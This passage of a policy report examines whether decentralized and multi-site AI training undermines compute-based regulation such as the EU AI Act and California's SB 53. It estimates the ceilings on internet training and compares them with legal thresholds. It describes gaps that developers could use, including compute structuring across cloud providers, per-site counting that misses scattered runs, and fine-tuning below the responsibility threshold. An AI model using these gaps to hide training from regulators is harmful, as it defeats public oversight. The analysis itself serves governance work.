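Epoch calculates that these ceilings allow runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, so growth could continue for 3 to 6 years. If runs grew 20-fold a year, growth would last only 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch's estimate of 3 to 6 years fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which internet runs gain on the frontier, so Epoch may have used that rate by mistake. The table shows the corrected durations and how large frontier runs would be by then if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level at the end of 2025.

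| Ceiling | Largest internet run (FLOP) | Years to reach it | Frontier run by then (FLOP) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 200 times |
| Bitcoin's investment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 16 times |

The correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion, because the networks would reach their limits sooner, while still far behind the frontier. DiLoCo's inefficiency would widen the gap. If a network of 10,000 nodes needs six times as much compute for the same result, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained at a single site with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Grok 4's level. Longer runs would help little, because Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomical, and that is less than three times the 100 days assumed here.

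Epoch also estimates how much the networks themselves could grow, but its figures conflict. It says they could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, yet the maximum sizes it estimates are only about 3 to 400 times the 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it gives for the largest network, Covenant AI's Templar. The Templar figure is probably the mistake. Templar trained Covenant-72B, and the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with all 20 nodes. At Epoch's figure, the whole run would have taken six days. The lower figure puts the maximum sizes at 30 to 4,000 times Templar's, close to the range Epoch gives.

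The best argument for a higher ceiling is based on the size of Bitcoin's network. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long, the founder of Pluralis, put the network's average power consumption in 2022 at about 17 gigawatts, far more than any AI company then had. A network with that much power for AI chips could keep up with the frontier until about 2028. But Bitcoin's machines can't train models, and AI hardware costs much more per watt. At the prices in Epoch's 10-gigawatt design, 17 gigawatts of data centers would cost about $400 billion, over ten times what Bitcoin's participants have invested.

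### Growth in 2026

Training over the internet did not keep growing twentyfold a year in 2026. Growth at that rate from Covenant-72B's level in March would have led to a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by early December, but no run completed since then seems to have matched even Covenant-72B's size.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in the spring. Its successor there, Teutonic, planned a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If such a model used all its parameters on every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or almost 50 years on a network with Templar's speed. By August, Teutonic had instead produced a model with 10 billion parameters. Participants separately tried to improve the best existing version, and 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded, according to dendriteholdings'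 *Teutonic-I 10B*. This method requires very little communication, but it doesn't combine the participants' computing power in each update.

Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that Chutes, another Bittensor project, had demonstrated training a larger model, with 176 billion parameters, across four nodes. This was a test of the method, not a full training run.

The gap between decentralized training and the frontier has probably widened. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, with about 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B, but companies often don't disclose their training compute. Meanwhile, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

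## Do the results undermine regulation that watches large computing sites?

The results mostly do not undermine this kind of regulation for multi-site training, because one company still owns or rents every site and each one is hard to hide. Training over the internet is a bigger problem for regulators, although the runs completed so far are far below the thresholds that the EU and California set for the most capable models.

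Some legal duties begin when a model's training compute passes a certain total. Debates about decentralized training often confuse these duties with a government's ability to detect a training run. Spreading out the chips can make a run harder to detect, but it doesn't change the total, so a developer can have legal duties for a run that no regulator knows about.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware from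 attack.

The location of the chips plays no part in the count. One of the two methods in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × average share of that speed achieved

A company with 23 sites would have to count the compute from all of them, including what it used for fine-tuning and for generating its own synthetic training data, even data it later discarded. A foreign company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

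California's SB 53 has a higher threshold, covering developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). It requires them to be transparent about their models and report incidents. It also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

Under the EU's rules, providers estimate their own compute, and should do so before a large run starts. Detection matters when a developer doesn't report a run. A regulator may still learn of the model when it comes on the market, and can then estimate the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, if the developer has published them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan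 (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But to supervise or stop a run, a regulator has to know about it during training.

### Why monitoring can survive multi-site training

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper that set out the case for compute governance, and Konstantin Pilz, another researcher in the field, told Transformer that fears about multi-site training were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track how many chips those companies buy, wherever they install them. Cloud providers keep records of customers who rent chips and measure how heavily each one uses the hardware and the network. Heim and Pilz also argued that the individual sites would still be too large to hide and that laying fiber between them would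 require conspicuous construction.

Epoch's 10-gigawatt design spreads training across 23 sites. Regulators would probably be able to spot each site, because its power supply would be several hundred megawatts, far more than most data centers have. Whether they would recognize the sites as one cluster depends on whether the rules count sites separately or together. If a government required companies to register every data center above one gigawatt, none of the 23 would have to be registered, although together they would use ten gigawatts.

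A compute threshold applied to each site would have a similar flaw. In Epoch's design, each site would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations on average, which is 20 times California's threshold. The regulator would notice the run but underestimate its compute by a factor of 23. If the threshold rose to 10²⁸ operations, a regulator counting by site would miss the run, while one counting by owner or by training run would not. The EU and California already count by model, so this flaw mainly matters for possible rules on registering or inspecting data centers.

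Fiber construction is a less reliable sign than the sites themselves. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States already has large amounts of unused fiber that companies could use for multi-site training, though they would still have to buy or lease it. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer, said Microsoft alone had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies.

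Rented chips are harder to track than a company's own. A developer might divide one run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole, a practice known as compute structuring. Heim and Pilz propose that providers share information through a government program. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are also fairly optimistic about detection, based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection may be possible, but thought in 2025 that work on identifying customers and monitoring their workloads was moving too slowly.

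Heim and Pilz therefore make a good case that governments could keep track of multi-site training, but they don't show that governments do. Satellite images can show a data center but not who rents its chips or why. Companies have that information, and a government needs either their cooperation or the legal power to demand it.

### Why lagging behind the frontier does not settle the matter

Clark (2025) observed that much AI policy assumes very few organizations can gather enough computing power for AI training. Training over the internet could make that assumption false for smaller models well before it does for the largest.

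Epoch AI concludes that internet projects limit which models regulation can reach, at least if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centers. If internet networks could train models using up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator that watched only large sites could miss models trained with that much compute or less, however closely it watched. It could still find the much larger training runs at the frontier. Epoch's forecast that the networks will not catch up with the frontier this decade is reassuring only about those larger runs.

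The thresholds in the two laws are fixed numbers, so a model can exceed them and still be far behind the frontier. The table compares the thresholds with the two internet runs of 2026, Grok 4, and a hypothetical 100-day run on a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | 0.3% | 0.03% |
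| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% | 0.5% |
| Folding@home-sized network | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000% | 500% |

To reach the EU threshold in 100 days, a network would have to sustain about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, some 14 times the speed implied by the Covenant-72B run. If the training lasted nine months, the network would need about five times that run's speed. Folding@home exceeded both required speeds, although Kryś and colleagues caution that its work was very different from AI training. A model that reached the threshold would fall under the EU's strictest rules even if frontier runs were by then 200 times larger.

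Covenant-72B has already passed a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute, above which the European Commission generally treats a model that generates text as "general-purpose". Providers that offer such models in the EU have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the Commission, providers of open-source models are exempt from some other duties but not from these two, and they lose the exemption above 10²⁵ FLOP.

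Better training methods complicate this further because they let developers do more with the same amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given result halved each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Developers could then reach the capabilities that worried legislators when they chose a threshold while using much less compute than that threshold.

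The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technological developments make this necessary, but there are reasons to move it in either direction. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would single out the leading models again, but it would also leave more internet-trained models outside the strictest rules, even as those models became more capable. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk if its training compute is below the threshold.

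Inefficient training has the opposite effect, because the law counts the operations that the chips perform, not the quality of the resulting model. If a network of 10,000 nodes needs six times as much compute as a single site, as Epoch's extrapolation suggests, a model it trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be about as good as one trained at a single site with 1.7 × 10²⁴. Such networks would therefore reach the threshold with less capable models than large companies would.

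Some critics would give up on compute thresholds for most purposes. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts them as a temporary way to make a few leading companies talk to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose costs on developers. Training over the internet strengthens this objection where enforcement depends on finding the hardware. It does less to undermine a duty to report, because an honest organizer can add up the compute of a scattered network much as a company does for its own data centers.

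### Visible projects without a clear owner

Internet projects have so far done little to hide. They recruit participants publicly, and the organizers of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B published the size of their models, the amount of training data and the number of contributors. A regulator could have learned of both runs from public information.

Establishing who is responsible can be harder. If several people or organizations develop a model for a collaborative project, the European Commission usually regards the project's coordinator as the provider, but in some cases the provider might be the collaborative itself. Covenant AI and Pluralis each look like a coordinator, but some developers want to build peer-to-peer networks without one. A fine would be difficult to collect from such a network, and restricting access to its model would not remove copies already downloaded.

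Even an organizer willing to comply might struggle to meet the duty to protect the model and the hardware. In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant holds a full copy of the model on equipment that the organizer doesn't control. If the run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the organizer would need to explain to the Commission why this arrangement is secure enough.

Kryś and colleagues worry that if a peer-to-peer network both trained and ran a dangerous model on its members' computers, there could be no obvious way to shut the model down. Openly released models are already harder to shut down, but running a large one for many users still requires expensive hardware, usually in a large cluster, where authorities could intervene. A peer-to-peer network would give them no comparable place to intervene. Kryś and colleagues add that people in the field, including Long of Pluralis, recognize the problem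 but have no clear solution.

The runs of 2026 had not reached that point. All the data in the Pluralis run passed through layers that the company kept on its own machines, so it could have stopped the training by switching those machines off. It would not have the same control over copies of a finished model once others had them.

Kryś and colleagues' other main concern is proliferation, the spread of advanced capabilities to many more people and groups. They see internet training as one possible cause, along with more efficient algorithms and hardware. Internet training would matter more if the companies that now release their models openly stopped, because internet projects could then become an important source of unrestricted models.

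Kryś and colleagues don't conclude that governments should prevent AI training over the internet. Such training could give people an alternative to a few powerful companies, and it could allow models to learn from private data that never leaves its owner's computers. They recommend assessing how much these projects add to existing risk. If internet-trained models stay far behind the frontier and society develops adequate defenses in the meantime, they think intervention may be unnecessary.

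### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Pilz's case is strongest for pretraining. Reinforcement learning requires less communication than pretraining, so Transformer warned that a shift toward it could remove the need for large facilities or major fiber construction, which both make a training run easy to notice.

It also allows smaller computers to contribute, because a machine that only generates attempts at tasks needs enough memory to run the model, not to train it. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

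Compute used to generate attempts on such machines presumably still counts toward the legal total, because the European Commission tells providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For INTELLECT-2, generating attempts took four times as much compute as the updates, so the full count would be five times the compute for the updates alone.

But many projects of this kind start from a model that someone else has trained. Under the guidelines, a group that modifies another provider's model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven times the compute of Covenant-72B. Reinforcement learning that uses less compute than this might still improve the model considerably, and the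 group could then have no legal responsibility for the new version, even if the regulator knew all about the project.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Kryś and colleagues call for faster work on detecting compute structuring. They suggest that cloud providers verify customers' identities and monitor workloads, and that chips include mechanisms to help with these checks. These measures suit rented chips in data centers better than computers that volunteers own. For volunteer computers, they wanted a precise estimate of how much computing power internet networks could assemble. Epoch's comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin, published five months later, provide a rough estimate.

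In a 2026 modeling study, Rahman found that rules based only on the size of computing clusters may not be enough, and recommended also using measures such as tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. Both would give regulators information that doesn't depend on finding a large computing site.

Kryś and colleagues also suggest that governments give more weight to memory speed and to the equipment that links chips within a node when setting export controls on advanced chips. They expect such controls to remain useful because the new training methods reduce communication between chips but not the compute that training requires.
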